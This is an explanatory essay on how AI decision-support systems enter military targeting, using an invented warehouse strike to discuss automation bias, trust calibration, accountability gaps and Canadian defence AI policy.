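# Human-machine teaming and accountability in AI-supported military decisions

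## How AI enters a military decision

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence reports, pick out vehicles in satellite images, draft supply plans and propose targets for attack. In most of these uses an officer still makes the formal decision. The software is a decision support system, which analyses data and offers findings or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. Using it is a form of human-machine teaming, in which people and software divide a task and each affects what the other does. According to the Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023), the machine can be a robot or a program with no physical form, and the overwhelming majority of interactions are with such programs.

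Early decision-support programs applied rules written by experts, while newer ones learn statistical patterns from data and can combine many sources at once. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) divides the outputs into descriptions (this report matters), forecasts (these troops will probably move north) and recommendations (strike this target with that weapon). Some systems also help carry out the decision. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists automating steps needed to carry out a decision among the defining functions of a decision-support system. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to combine intelligence and manage targets, can send a fire order to an artillery unit once a person approves, so a recommendation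 and the means of acting on it may appear on the same screen.

### One target, from finding to assessment

The targeting cycle is the series of steps from finding a possible target, through checking and approval, to the strike and its assessment. NATO's targeting doctrine of November 2021, *AJP-3.9*, divides the cycle into six phases, and Blanchard and Bruun condense several national versions into four. In practice, the steps overlap and staffs repeat them.

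An invented case shows where software enters a military decision. A coalition wants to stop rocket fire on a port. An armed group kept rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a nearby town until the spring. The group has since left and a food wholesaler now rents the building, but the coalition's staff do not know this.

The cycle begins with the commander's aims and the limits that political leaders set. Blanchard and Bruun judge that AI support for this phase is still mostly aspirational, though wargaming software may influence the aims indirectly.

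To find rocket stores, software searches satellite images, intercepted messages and location data for patterns that resemble known sites. The Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* considers AI well suited to this work because it involves recognising patterns and spotting anomalies across many sensors. The analyst sees a marker on a map, a label ("probable munitions store") and a confidence figure. She can open the images, compare them with other sites and request a new image. The confidence figure is harder for her to check. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that image classifiers can give wrong answers with high confidence, and that a model trained on European or winter scenes may fail in a desert. The analyst also cannot realistically inspect the thousands of buildings that the software did not flag.

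**Development.** Staff now build a file on the warehouse. Under NATO's basic standard, the file covers the warehouse's identification, location, function, significance and description; later stages add what planners need for an attack. Software can collect the material and rank the warehouse against other candidates. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an illustrative case in which analysts receive a ranked list. Each entry includes confidence levels, sources and an estimate of collateral damage, meaning unintended harm to civilians and their property. An analyst can read the sources and change the order. But Blanchard and Bruun point out that a ranking also affects which potential targets the user looks at. People will study the warehouse if it comes fourth, but a site ranked four-hundredth may get no human attention, although nobody decided to ignore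 it.

**Vetting.** Someone must then check that the intelligence behind the proposed target is accurate and current. NATO calls this quality control and gives it to the intelligence staff. It is the best chance to discover the wholesaler. Software can remove one familiar source of error by keeping a single shared record of targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe air planners who keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides, so copies at different headquarters stop matching. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list, which names protected places, another may still be working from an old copy and attack it.

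The system does not correct an outdated fact that everyone shares. If the newest photograph of the warehouse dates from March, every headquarters will see that photograph. The vetting officer can check the date of each source, ask whether two reports come from the same informant, and order fresh surveillance. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco fear that officers will do less of this if they believe the system "already cross-checks everything".

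**Legal review.** Under NATO doctrine, a board of operations, intelligence and legal staff, chaired by the commander or a delegate, decides whether a target is valid. Calling something a target does not make an attack on it lawful. Before any engagement in an armed conflict, NATO requires an assessment of military necessity, distinction (telling military objectives from civilians and civilian objects), proportionality and precautions. Software can model the blast and map nearby clinics and water pipes. The legal adviser sees a damage estimate and can ask which weapon, time of day and population data it is based on.

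The estimate cannot determine proportionality, which depends on whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that humans must make that judgment, though they may take the software's output into account. The estimate also depends on the label from the first step. If the file describes an arms store, the count may leave out the wholesaler's packers.

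Planners choose a weapon and an aircraft for a target, such as a warehouse, and a commander with what NATO calls target engagement authority approves or refuses the attack. For planned American air strikes, the whole process takes 72 hours, and the target list closes 36 hours before the flying day. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to allocate aircraft in minutes. Staff could then strike sooner or spend longer reviewing the plan.

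The commander sees a few options and their estimated effects. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a case in which time runs short. A target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already on station, and the system offers a munition with a larger blast radius and a revised damage estimate. The commander can still refuse, wait or ask for alternatives, but cannot repeat the vetting in those few minutes.

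Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that AI decision-support systems structure a decision before the human enters it. Any human staff that briefs a general does the same, so the objection counts against software in particular only if software differs from a staff in some relevant way. Speed and volume are two differences. Another is that a general can ask a staff officer why a warehouse is on the target list and press for a better answer, whereas a system may be unable to give a true one.

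To strike, the crew needs positive identification, which NATO describes as reasonable certainty that the object is a valid military objective, judged by its function and location. Software can hold the camera on the building and raise an alert if something changes. The crew can match the roof to the coordinates and break off if people appear in the yard. These checks mostly confirm the building's location. They reveal less about its function, because a warehouse full of flour looks much like one full of rockets from the air.

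After a strike, assessment software compares before-and-after images of the target and drafts a damage report. An analyst reviewing a strike on a suspected rocket store might see a collapsed roof and the word "destroyed", but she can also ask why no stored rockets exploded. If she doesn't, the strike may be recorded as a success even if the building held no rockets, and mission reports like this one inform the next target list.

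The process described so far is deliberate targeting, which is used against places that staff know about in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that come up during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. The same checks apply, but staff have much less time for each.

### Support systems, autonomous weapons and the loop

In the warehouse case, a person stood between the software's output and the explosion at every step. But once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Such a weapon need not contain AI, and some writers include landmines in the category. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from support systems by how their mistakes lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a support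 system causes harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. Designers and commanders therefore limit an autonomous weapon's target types, area and duration of operation, and may add a way to switch it off. For a support system, preventing harm depends heavily on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard its output.

According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. The paper warns that looser limits on their use, together with swarms and AI in targeting, could erode those restraints.

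A human is "in the loop" when a person must approve before anyone or anything acts on the system's output, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. The American Patriot air defence system allows either arrangement. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected; in "auto-fire" mode, the system engages it independently. Blanchard and Bruun conclude from this that whether a system is a support system or an autonomous weapon can depend more on settings and orders than on the equipment.

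A person is "in the loop" if they have authority over a decision, regardless of how much they know or how long they have to decide. An officer who approves forty warehouse files in an hour is in the loop for every one of them. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that the phrase creates a false sense of security, because placing a person in front of a machine does not remove the risks of using it.

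### Trust, reliance and two ways of going wrong

Kahn gives the example of an F/A-18 fighter launching by catapult from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle the aircraft needs to clear the deck, and the Navy instructs pilots to keep their hands off the control stick because manual correction makes a crash more likely. The example shows the difference between three ideas that people treat as one in ordinary speech.

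Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves to be relied on for a given task under given conditions. During a launch, an aircraft's computer is more trustworthy than even an elite pilot, but that implies nothing about how well it would choose targets. Trust is a person's belief or attitude about how far a system can be relied on, and reliance is what the person does with the system, whatever they say they believe. Trust and reliance can differ between pilots even when the computer is equally trustworthy. A nervous pilot who doubts the computer but obeys the manual relies on it without trusting it. Another pilot may trust it completely and still grab the stick by reflex.

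Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, also treat trust as a person's confidence rather than a trait built into the machine. They report that researchers measure it with questionnaires, with brain recordings and by watching whether people take a system's advice. The trust people report on a questionnaire may not match how much they rely on the system. They use "calibration" to mean the match between a user's trust and what the technology can do, so calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's actual reliability.

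Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish two forms of it in *What is Human in Judgment?*. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong guidance. For example, an analyst accepts the label "probable munitions store" for a warehouse, although the photograph shows a delivery lorry with a wholesaler's name on it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. For example, nobody looks at the house behind the warehouse, where a family lives, because the software did not mark it. Omissions are harder to notice afterwards because they leave no bad recommendation on file.

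Algorithm aversion, the opposite failure, means rejecting a system's advice when following it would have been better. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

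Not every bad outcome is a result of bias or aversion. A person who sensibly follows a very reliable system will sometimes act on a wrong recommendation, and a person who sensibly doubts a poor system will sometimes reject good advice. We can only call a mistake bias or aversion if we know how reliable the system was and what else the person could have known at the time.

### Explaining a decision and answering for it

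Explainability is how far a system can give people a usable and true account of why it produced an output. A list of the model's numerical settings might be true but useless to the analyst. A fluent paragraph about suspicious lorries might be easy to use even if it had little to do with what drove the label. Konaev and colleagues give the example of a soldier driving in a partly unmanned convoy, who should be able to ask what the system will do if it meets an obstacle and get the answer in language a driver understands. For the warehouse, the useful answer would be that the label rests mainly on images from March.

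Explanations also matter after a strike, because someone may have to account for the decision. Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame or praise for what happened, given what they knew and could control. Legal liability concerns whether the law imposes a punishment or a duty to pay compensation. Accountability means having to explain a decision and face consequences for it, which may be much less severe than a trial. For example, an army can remove a careless commander who has committed no crime. The ICRC told the United Nations in 2025 that the humans using a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law, and that they remain accountable for their determinations. Some philosophers and lawyers argue, however, that AI can create a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm.

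The warehouse example leaves three questions open. Did the analyst, the vetting officer and the commander rely on the software as much as was warranted, or did they rely on it too much at some point when a telephone call would have found the wholesaler? Would an explanation of the label have led the analyst to look for newer images, or only made her more confident in the label? If the strike kills the packers, who is accountable for their deaths?

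## What it means for trust to match reliability

How far an analyst should rely on her software is an old engineering question, first asked about factories, ships and cockpits. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews that research and gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. When the automatic navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Following Parasuraman and Riley (1997), Lee and See call inappropriate reliance "misuse" and the rejection of capable automation "disuse". Automation bias and algorithm aversion are later names for much the same failures.

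### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Sheridan had argued since 1975 that trust might govern how people deal with machines, as it governs how they deal with each other. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) traces the ideal of calibrated trust to Muir in 1987. Lee and See built on the work of Sheridan and Muir. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is uncertain and has something to lose. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and a person's confidence in her own skill can break the link between trust and reliance.

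Trust can be well calibrated on average and still be of little use. Suppose an analyst uses three image classifiers that are right 60%, 80% and 95% of the time, and she expects them to be right 76%, 78% and 81% of the time. Her average expectation is correct, but she hardly distinguishes the poor classifier from the excellent one. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

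Trust can also vary in its specificity, which has two forms. Functional specificity means that trust attaches to particular functions of a system, so an analyst might trust it to find tanks but not to recognise munitions stores. Temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in the system's reliability over time and between situations. If dust made a classifier perform worse, an analyst whose trust had high temporal specificity would trust it less on a dusty afternoon than on a clear morning.

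The information behind trust matters too. Lee and See divide it into performance (what the system has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for), and they say that trust based on only one of the three tends to be fragile. In the warehouse case from the previous section, performance information, such as a good record of finding rocket stores, would not have helped the analyst much. She needed to know about process, because the label rested on images from March.

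Military writers took up calibration but not always the rest. Konaev and colleagues found that few US military research programmes on AI or autonomy studied trust in human-machine teams directly, and that defence researchers preferred to "build trust into the system" through technical features. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, go further and represent trust as a single number in a simulation. The AI's authority in their model grows with trust and with the awareness of the situation that person and machine share, and shrinks with uncertainty:

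change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

One model of AI authority uses the example of a proportionality assessment for a cyber attack on a city's air defence network. Trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35. At these values the terms for shared awareness and uncertainty cancel out, so only trust increases the AI's authority. The model cannot represent an officer who trusts the AI's map of hospital data links but distrusts its estimate of how long an outage will last. It also contains no data from human users, so it cannot show how real officers would behave.

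### Two judges and one building

A calculation for an invented case shows why a single level of trust is not enough. An analyst and a program each decide whether a building is a munitions store. The program is right 90% of the time and the analyst 75%. Their errors are independent, so when one is wrong, the other is no more or less likely to be wrong.

The program and the analyst are both right in 67.5% of cases (0.90 × 0.75). The program is right and the analyst wrong in 22.5%, and the analyst is right and the program wrong in 7.5%. In the remaining 2.5%, both are wrong, and they give the same wrong answer because there are only two possible answers.

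The analyst's policy matters only in the 30% of cases where she and the program disagree. If she always follows the program, she is redundant, and the final answer is right 90% of the time. Suppose instead that she follows it in 80% of the disagreements where it is right and in 30% of those where it is wrong. The final answer is then right in 67.5 + 18 + 5.25 = 90.75% of cases, slightly better than the program alone.

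She follows the program in 67.5% of all disagreements under this policy. If she followed it just as often but chose the cases at random, she would be right 85.1% of the time. She relies on the program equally in both cases, so the difference of more than five points comes entirely from her telling good advice from bad.

She also would not do better if she knew the program was 90% reliable and matched that figure by following it in 90% of disagreements. She would then be right 88.5% of the time, which is worse than if she followed it every time. The 90% figure is also the wrong one to use when they disagree, because the program is right in only 75% of those cases.

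Good advice is three times as common as bad advice in the disagreements, so the analyst beats the program only if she rejects bad advice at more than three times the rate at which she rejects good advice. If she rejects 20% of the good advice, she must reject more than 60% of the bad, and in the example she rejects 70%. This is a demanding standard for someone less accurate than the machine she is checking, which is why adding a person to a good system can easily make the results worse.

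Everything so far assumes that the analyst and the program make errors independently. Suppose instead that they use the same database, and that any outdated record that misleads the program also misleads her. Her overall accuracy is still 75% and the program's is still 90%, but she is now never right when the program is wrong.

| What the analyst does when she disagrees with the program | Right answers, independent errors | Right answers, analyst shares every program error |
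|---|---|---|
| Keeps her own answer | 75% | 75% |
| Follows the program in 67.5% of cases, at random | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| Always follows the program | 90% | 90% |
| Follows it in 80% of cases where it is right and 30% where it is wrong | 90.75% | 87% |

In the last row, her judgment is as good as before, but there is no longer any bad advice for her to catch, and she still rejects a fifth of the good advice. Much less overlap between her errors and the program's is enough to remove the gain. When their errors are independent, she is right in 75% of the cases the program gets wrong. If that figure falls to 60%, her careful policy yields exactly 90%, the same as the program alone.

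Agreement between the analyst and the program also becomes misleading when they make the same errors. An answer they agree on is right about 96% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 88% if the analyst shares all the program's errors, which is below the program's own average. When a vetting officer finds that the program, the analyst and a second headquarters all call the warehouse a rocket store, all three may be relying on the same March photograph.

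### Why a better system can get less scrutiny

A different problem arises when software proposes many targets, because a small difference in accuracy can then mean many more errors. Suppose, in another invented example, that software proposes 1,000 targets and 20 of them are wrong. Careful reviewers who catch 80% of the errors let 4 wrong targets through, and careless reviewers who catch 20% let 16 through. If both groups approve all the good targets, the final list is 99.6% right with the careful reviewers and 98.4% right with the careless ones. The careless reviewers approve 12 more wrong targets, though a report on accuracy would barely show the difference.

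An officer who reads 40 of these files an hour will meet a wrong one about every 75 minutes. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she spends more than eight hours checking for each wrong file. With a system that was wrong 10% of the time, she would spend an hour and 40 minutes. Checking finds fewer errors for the time spent as the system improves, so some theorists regard reduced checking as a sensible adaptation rather than a lapse. A larger share of her objections would also be mistaken. If she catches 16 of the 20 wrong targets in 1,000 files but also rejects 5% of the good ones, 49 of her 65 objections are mistaken, and a busy commander might well stop listening.

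*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that operators are more likely to monitor too little when a system is highly reliable. In one experiment it describes, people detected more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch errors when they are using a generally reliable system while doing several tasks at once at the end of a shift. Mind wandering may not explain the weaker monitoring of reliable systems, since *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* reports that it did not depend on how reliable the automation was.

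How hard a system's advice is to check matters separately from how accurate it is, and the worst combination is a system that is seldom wrong but whose errors are hard to see. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed earlier studies and found automation bias even in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis in which the advice was hard to verify. The prevailing view had been that the bias came from doing several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera connect it with cognitive load, the mental effort a decision demands, but few of the studies they reviewed reported a statistical test against a control condition. An experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* also counts against a simple link with load, because neither harder tasks nor interruptions changed the number of automation bias errors. Lyell and Coiera's finding about verification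 is still relevant to targeting, since in the warehouse case the building's location was easy to check but its contents were not.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues asked 193 people, mostly novices, to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, with advice from an aid that was correct in either 65% or 90% of trials. Among those who saw the aid's full calculations, people with the less reliable aid rejected 76% of its wrong recommendations, and people with the more reliable aid rejected 65%. Reliability made no difference among those who saw less detail, and it had no significant effect across the whole experiment. There is therefore some evidence that people are less vigilant with a more reliable aid, but it is uneven. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes another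 study, in which radiologists often followed wrong advice after a run of correct suggestions. The researchers did not vary the accuracy of the advice, so the study cannot show that the earlier correct suggestions caused the errors.

*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) cites John Zerilli and colleagues for the stronger claim that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, and that systems more prone to failure are typically safer because they keep people alert. The number of wrong targets that get through is the number proposed, times the error rate, times the share of errors that reviewers miss. If the errors in 1,000 proposals fall from 350 to 100 while the catch rate drops from 76% to 65%, as in the experiment's clearest result, the errors that get through fall from 84 to 35, so the more reliable system is still much safer.

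The claim can hold under other conditions. If reviewers caught 90% of a worse system's 100 errors but only 20% of a better system's 20, ten errors would get through with the worse system and 16 with the better one. A commander who used the better system to approve five times as many targets could also lose the benefit of its higher reliability. But according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), people often underestimate imperfect aids, and once reliability falls below roughly 70–75%, they may do worse with the aid than without it.

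An army cannot ensure that trust matches reliability simply by having sceptics do the vetting. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. They raise the possibility that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

### Pfaff's case for fit

Lee's work has moved beyond appropriate reliance, the aim stated in the subtitle of the 2004 paper. In the subtitle of *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) replaced it with "responsivity and resilience". Pfaff, a retired colonel who directs a research department at the US Army War College, would go further and judge the whole system of people, data and software by how well it fits its environment.

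Pfaff accepts reliability as a standard for software that classifies objects. If a program labels something a tank, someone can in principle check, and developers can retrain the program if it was wrong. Plans and estimates of enemy intent are different, because the best available plan may fail and a plan based on a chance correlation may succeed. Pfaff uses John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which don't, and holds that a record of accuracy helps only with puzzles.

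In *Fighting with Data* (2026), Pfaff gives the example of armoured vehicles spread too widely for defence and too irregularly for attack. The software flags the pattern as odd. Soldiers guess that the formation is a feint or that it protects something valuable nearby, then look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either guess. Pfaff would assess this team of soldiers and software on three kinds of fit. Representational fit is whether the team's picture of the situation is accurate and intelligible, inferential fit is whether its explanations are plausible, and adaptive fit is whether it makes good decisions and learns from the results. Staffs would score these measures in every decision cycle and watch the trend.

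The two-judges calculation supports part of this. The program was 90% reliable throughout, but the analyst and program together scored from 75% to 90.75%, depending on how the analyst used the program and where the data came from. Testing the program alone would not reveal this variation.

Fit does not replace reliability. Pfaff measures fidelity by how accurately the system represents its surroundings, and anomaly detection by F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are true with the share of real anomalies that the system finds. Calculating an F1 score requires knowing which anomalies were real. Pfaff also writes that a decision can be fully assessed only after people have carried it out, which is a serious limitation when the decision is to bomb a building.

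Another of Pfaff's ideas, "cognitive resonance", could make matters worse. The measure, which Pfaff takes from Attila Putnoki and Tamás Orosz, runs from 0 to 1 and shows how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's changing preferences and expectations. Software that classified the warehouse as a rocket store would score well with a commander who already believed it was one. Pfaff warns elsewhere in the monograph that trust based on agreement with experience can reinforce bias, and cognitive resonance needs some protection against that.

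Matching trust to reliability also requires deciding what counts as good enough. Pfaff compares a fighting force to a predator, which doesn't need to catch all the prey it chases, "just enough to survive". But unlike a predator that misses and goes hungry, an air force that hits the wrong building harms other people. Pfaff does want systems to include legal and ethical constraints. Those constraints would have to be part of the test of whether a system is good enough, since a force can outpace its enemy while striking many wrong targets.

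The distinction between puzzles and mysteries also leaves more room for measuring reliability than Pfaff allows. A forecast that troops will move north within two days is about the future, but it can be checked after two days, and after a hundred such forecasts a staff knows how often the system is right. Plans are harder to assess because nobody sees how the rejected plan would have turned out. Much of target vetting is a puzzle anyway, since it concerns present facts, such as whether a building holds rockets or flour.

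### Whether trust is the wrong aim

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to the goal of matching trust to reliability. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. The hiker follows the advice, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust matched the tool's reliability, but that is little evidence that she decided well. She might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience.

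Decision theory distinguishes small-world problems, in which the options and possible outcomes are known even if their probabilities are not, from large-world problems, in which people may not know all the options or even what they want. Calibrating trust requires a correct answer to judge the system against, a stable standard and a fixed set of choices. Benk and Sokol argue that large-world problems often lack all three, and that researchers avoid this difficulty by turning them into small-world problems for their experiments. Benk and Sokol also point out that the AI can change a user's goals during the work, and with them the standard for judging its advice.

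Their title is stronger than their argument. They accept calibration for well-defined problems and reject it only as a general-purpose aim. Calibration therefore still applies to questions such as whether a vehicle is a tank. It fits much less well when a commander asks how to stop rocket fire on a port, because the software may offer a ranked list of warehouses when the better choice is to guard the port, negotiate or wait. The commander could have perfectly calibrated trust in the list and still not realize that it was the wrong thing to consult. The same objection applies to the two-judges calculation, which assumes that the right question is whether a building is a munitions store.

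Benk and Sokol make a conceptual argument without an experiment, so it is unknown whether their alternative, in which people and AI work out the uncertainties together, leads to better decisions. They acknowledge that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision a success, however sound her reasoning. Commanders face the same reaction after a bad strike, and an army that judged decisions only by the quality of the process might excuse too much.

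Their most practical point is about choosing a strategy before the decision arises. Following an AI's advice is a form of delegation, which is one of several strategies they take from Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit. Another is to adopt a rule in advance. For any building in a town, a coalition could require a new image and a second, independent source, regardless of the software's confidence level or the analyst's opinion of the software. In the warehouse case, that rule would have given the staff a good chance of finding the wholesaler even if they had all misjudged the software's reliability. It would also take time to follow, and staff chasing a moving target would be the first to ask for an exception.

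## What Canadian workshops and governance studies say

Armed forces often start developing rules, such as requiring a fresh image and a second source before any strike in a town, by holding a workshop. Officials, officers, academics and company staff discuss their concerns, and someone writes them up. Canada is a useful case because it held workshops both before and after an official AI strategy, so readers can trace a concern from a workshop into policy and see what became of it.

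### The workshops of 2021 and 2022

In autumn 2021 and winter 2022 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, ran a series of online workshops with Defence Research and Development Canada, the defence department's research agency. Participants came from the Department of National Defence and the Canadian Armed Forces (together DND/CAF), other parts of the federal government and leading AI research institutions. The workshops covered semi-autonomous systems, cybersecurity, and "pan-domain" command and control, which means directing forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace together. The organisers wanted ideas for defence research and for an AI strategy that the department had yet to publish. They used an "ideation approach", which meant generating ideas and possible solutions rather than testing systems or observing the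 people who use them.

*Artificial Intelligence for Defence and Security* (Araya, 2022) summarises the discussions and adds material on policy, regulation and ethics. The summary is written in a single voice, so readers can rarely tell a participant's view from Araya's.

The series examined what "trusted, explainable AI" for military operations would require, and most of Araya's answer concerns data. DND/CAF had no organisation-wide architecture for managing digital systems. Its data standards were inadequate, and its networks connected poorly with those of allies and other departments. An adversary could also "poison" a model's training data in ways too subtle for people to notice.

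One of Araya's remedies is a blockchain, a shared record that many computers hold and check so that nobody can alter an entry unnoticed. That would help against tampering, but not against a genuine record that is out of date, such as the March photograph of the warehouse.

Araya devotes less space to human-machine teaming. He predicts that how mixed teams delegate decisions, and how much people trust machines, will become increasingly central to command. He also warns that AI may speed up the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting until people cannot keep pace. These expectations are reasonable, but they are not based on observations of commanders at work. Nor is the forecast that mistakes with AI "very likely will" lead to catastrophe, which does not specify a rate, a period or a type of mistake.

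For Araya, trustworthiness belongs mainly to the system and its underlying data infrastructure. The report recommends governance mechanisms and oversight bodies, and notes Canada's contribution to NATO's AI strategy, but its recommendations name no officer or office that would answer for a bad decision. Araya also wants DND/CAF to adopt decentralised "kill webs", in which sensors, weapons and small units combine as needed without depending on one headquarters, so that an enemy could not disable the whole network by hitting a single point. This would make it harder for an investigator to find the person who decided on a strike, because many units and programs could each have contributed to it.

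In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Military Defence and Security* (CIGI, March 2022), Araya and Meg King conclude that a military built around data will need strong data security and governance, continuous retraining of staff and closer work with industry, which now leads much of the innovation. This makes trustworthiness depend largely on the institution. The duties they describe fall on the Canadian government and armed forces as institutions, and concern adapting rather than answering for harm.

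### What the strategy took up

Araya had called for a formal AI plan. Two years later the Department of National Defence (2024) published one jointly with the armed forces, promising that both would be "AI-enabled" by 2030 and would set up an AI Centre. The workshops may have influenced the strategy, as their organisers hoped. But its case for the Centre is based on the example of the United States, Australia and Britain, which already had their own.

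The document's most useful evidence is officials' admission that AI work in DND/CAF was fragmented, that each command was proceeding on its own, and that no roadmap existed. This is consistent with what Araya had reported. The admission is also fairly credible because a department gains little by looking disorganised, although one that wants money for a new centre has some reason to describe a gap.

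The Department of National Defence's strategy deals with trust mainly in *Line of Effort 3*, which covers ethics, safety and trust. Officials argue that people's willingness to use AI, especially in battle, will depend on their confidence in its safety and ethics, so the department must demonstrate that safety to achieve widespread adoption. The strategy thus treats too little trust as the problem. An officer who already approves forty target files an hour needs to be shown where the software fails instead. Elsewhere the strategy warns against "inappropriate reliance" on automated systems, but it gives no method for detecting it.

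The department says AI should perform consistently and reliably. Staff must justify and document any decision to use AI to support human judgment, be able to trace and explain the resulting decision, and understand their own responsibility and authority. Human involvement may be minimal in low-risk uses, but applications involving lethal force "must always retain the human in the loop". The strategy calls for explanations only "where possible".

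The Department of National Defence does not settle who is accountable for AI systems. It acknowledges that accountability may cut across existing structures, inside and outside the department and the Canadian Armed Forces, and that some military uses may fall outside federal policy. Where no law or policy applies, the department's branches must write guidance together. A vetting officer who receives a target list from an ally's software would still have to find out whose guidance covers it.

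The strategy also states that the volume and complexity of sensor data have already overwhelmed human analysts, and that people must always check AI outputs against expert judgment. These statements are hard to reconcile, because analysts who cannot get through the data can check only what the software selects from it. Keeping a human in the loop for lethal force therefore does not guard against errors of omission.

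The strategy reports a few measurements from trials. In one, defence researchers trained neural networks to recognise signs of coming failure, using three years of sensor data from the engines, generators, propeller shafts and gearboxes of selected navy ships. The networks predicted the need for repairs up to a week ahead 75% of the time. They also raised false alarms, but the strategy does not report how many, so an engineer could not work out what share of the alarms deserved attention. The result also doesn't show how engineers would respond to an alarm. Even so, the trial is a better guide to whether a ship's crew should rely on a program than general agreement that AI must be reliable.

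### Distributed agency and trust by design

In a CIGI brief published the year after the strategy, *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) argues that armed forces wrongly picture people directing machines from above. This argument challenges the strategy's language of tools and human control. Bode uses "agency" to mean the ability to make choices and act. In Bode's view, when people work with AI, that ability arises from their interaction and belongs fully to neither the people nor the AI, which Bode calls "distributed agency".

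In the warehouse case, the analyst chose to open the file. But the software had ranked it near the top of her list, developers had decided what would count as a munitions store, and a commander's deadline limited how long she could read. Removing any of these might have changed the outcome. Bode adds that many people and linked systems contribute to a real military decision, so a small loss of human judgment at each point can add up.

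Bode also criticises lists that assign tasks to people or machines according to what each does best. Such lists treat these strengths as fixed, but automating a task can create new weaknesses, such as failing vigilance in the person who now only watches. Bode's examples are American and British, but the Canadian strategy contains a similar table. It lists drawing conclusions from little data as a human strength and sustained attention as an AI strength. According to the accompanying text, the two can do better together than apart in many fields. There was such a gain in the two-judges calculation, but it was less than one percentage point.

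Bode treats trustworthiness as a property of the team and holds that armed forces should assess a human-machine team as a new entity. Accountability remains with humans because legal duties must be addressed to humans. But a person in the loop may become what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a process they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A rule that requires human approval could therefore make someone answerable for a decision without giving them control over it.

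If agency is distributed, everyone involved in a bad strike can say that someone else made the decision. Bode does not intend that conclusion, and stresses that people design these systems and must remain able to exercise judgment. The brief mentions proposals to share responsibility among designers and users, but does not specify each group's share.

Bode recommends that armed forces map their practices along a spectrum from mostly human to mostly machine agency, decide which are acceptable, and write guidelines. The spectrum has no scale, so two officers could place the same practice at opposite ends. Bode also suggests that machine-heavy arrangements may be less of a problem in data processing than in nominating targets. This is hard to reconcile with Bode's complaint that attention to the final approval distracts from the preparation of data. The processing of old images, for example,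 made the warehouse look like a target.

In a later CIGI brief, *Trust by Design*, Marijan (2025) describes trust in a way that is closer to something an armed force could check. Marijan wants states to treat trust as "assured reliance", backed by clear claims, evidence and accountability, which is closer to trustworthiness than to trust. Marijan adapts the phrase "trust by design" from a framework for industrial AI and applies it to the system, the organisation and relations between states.

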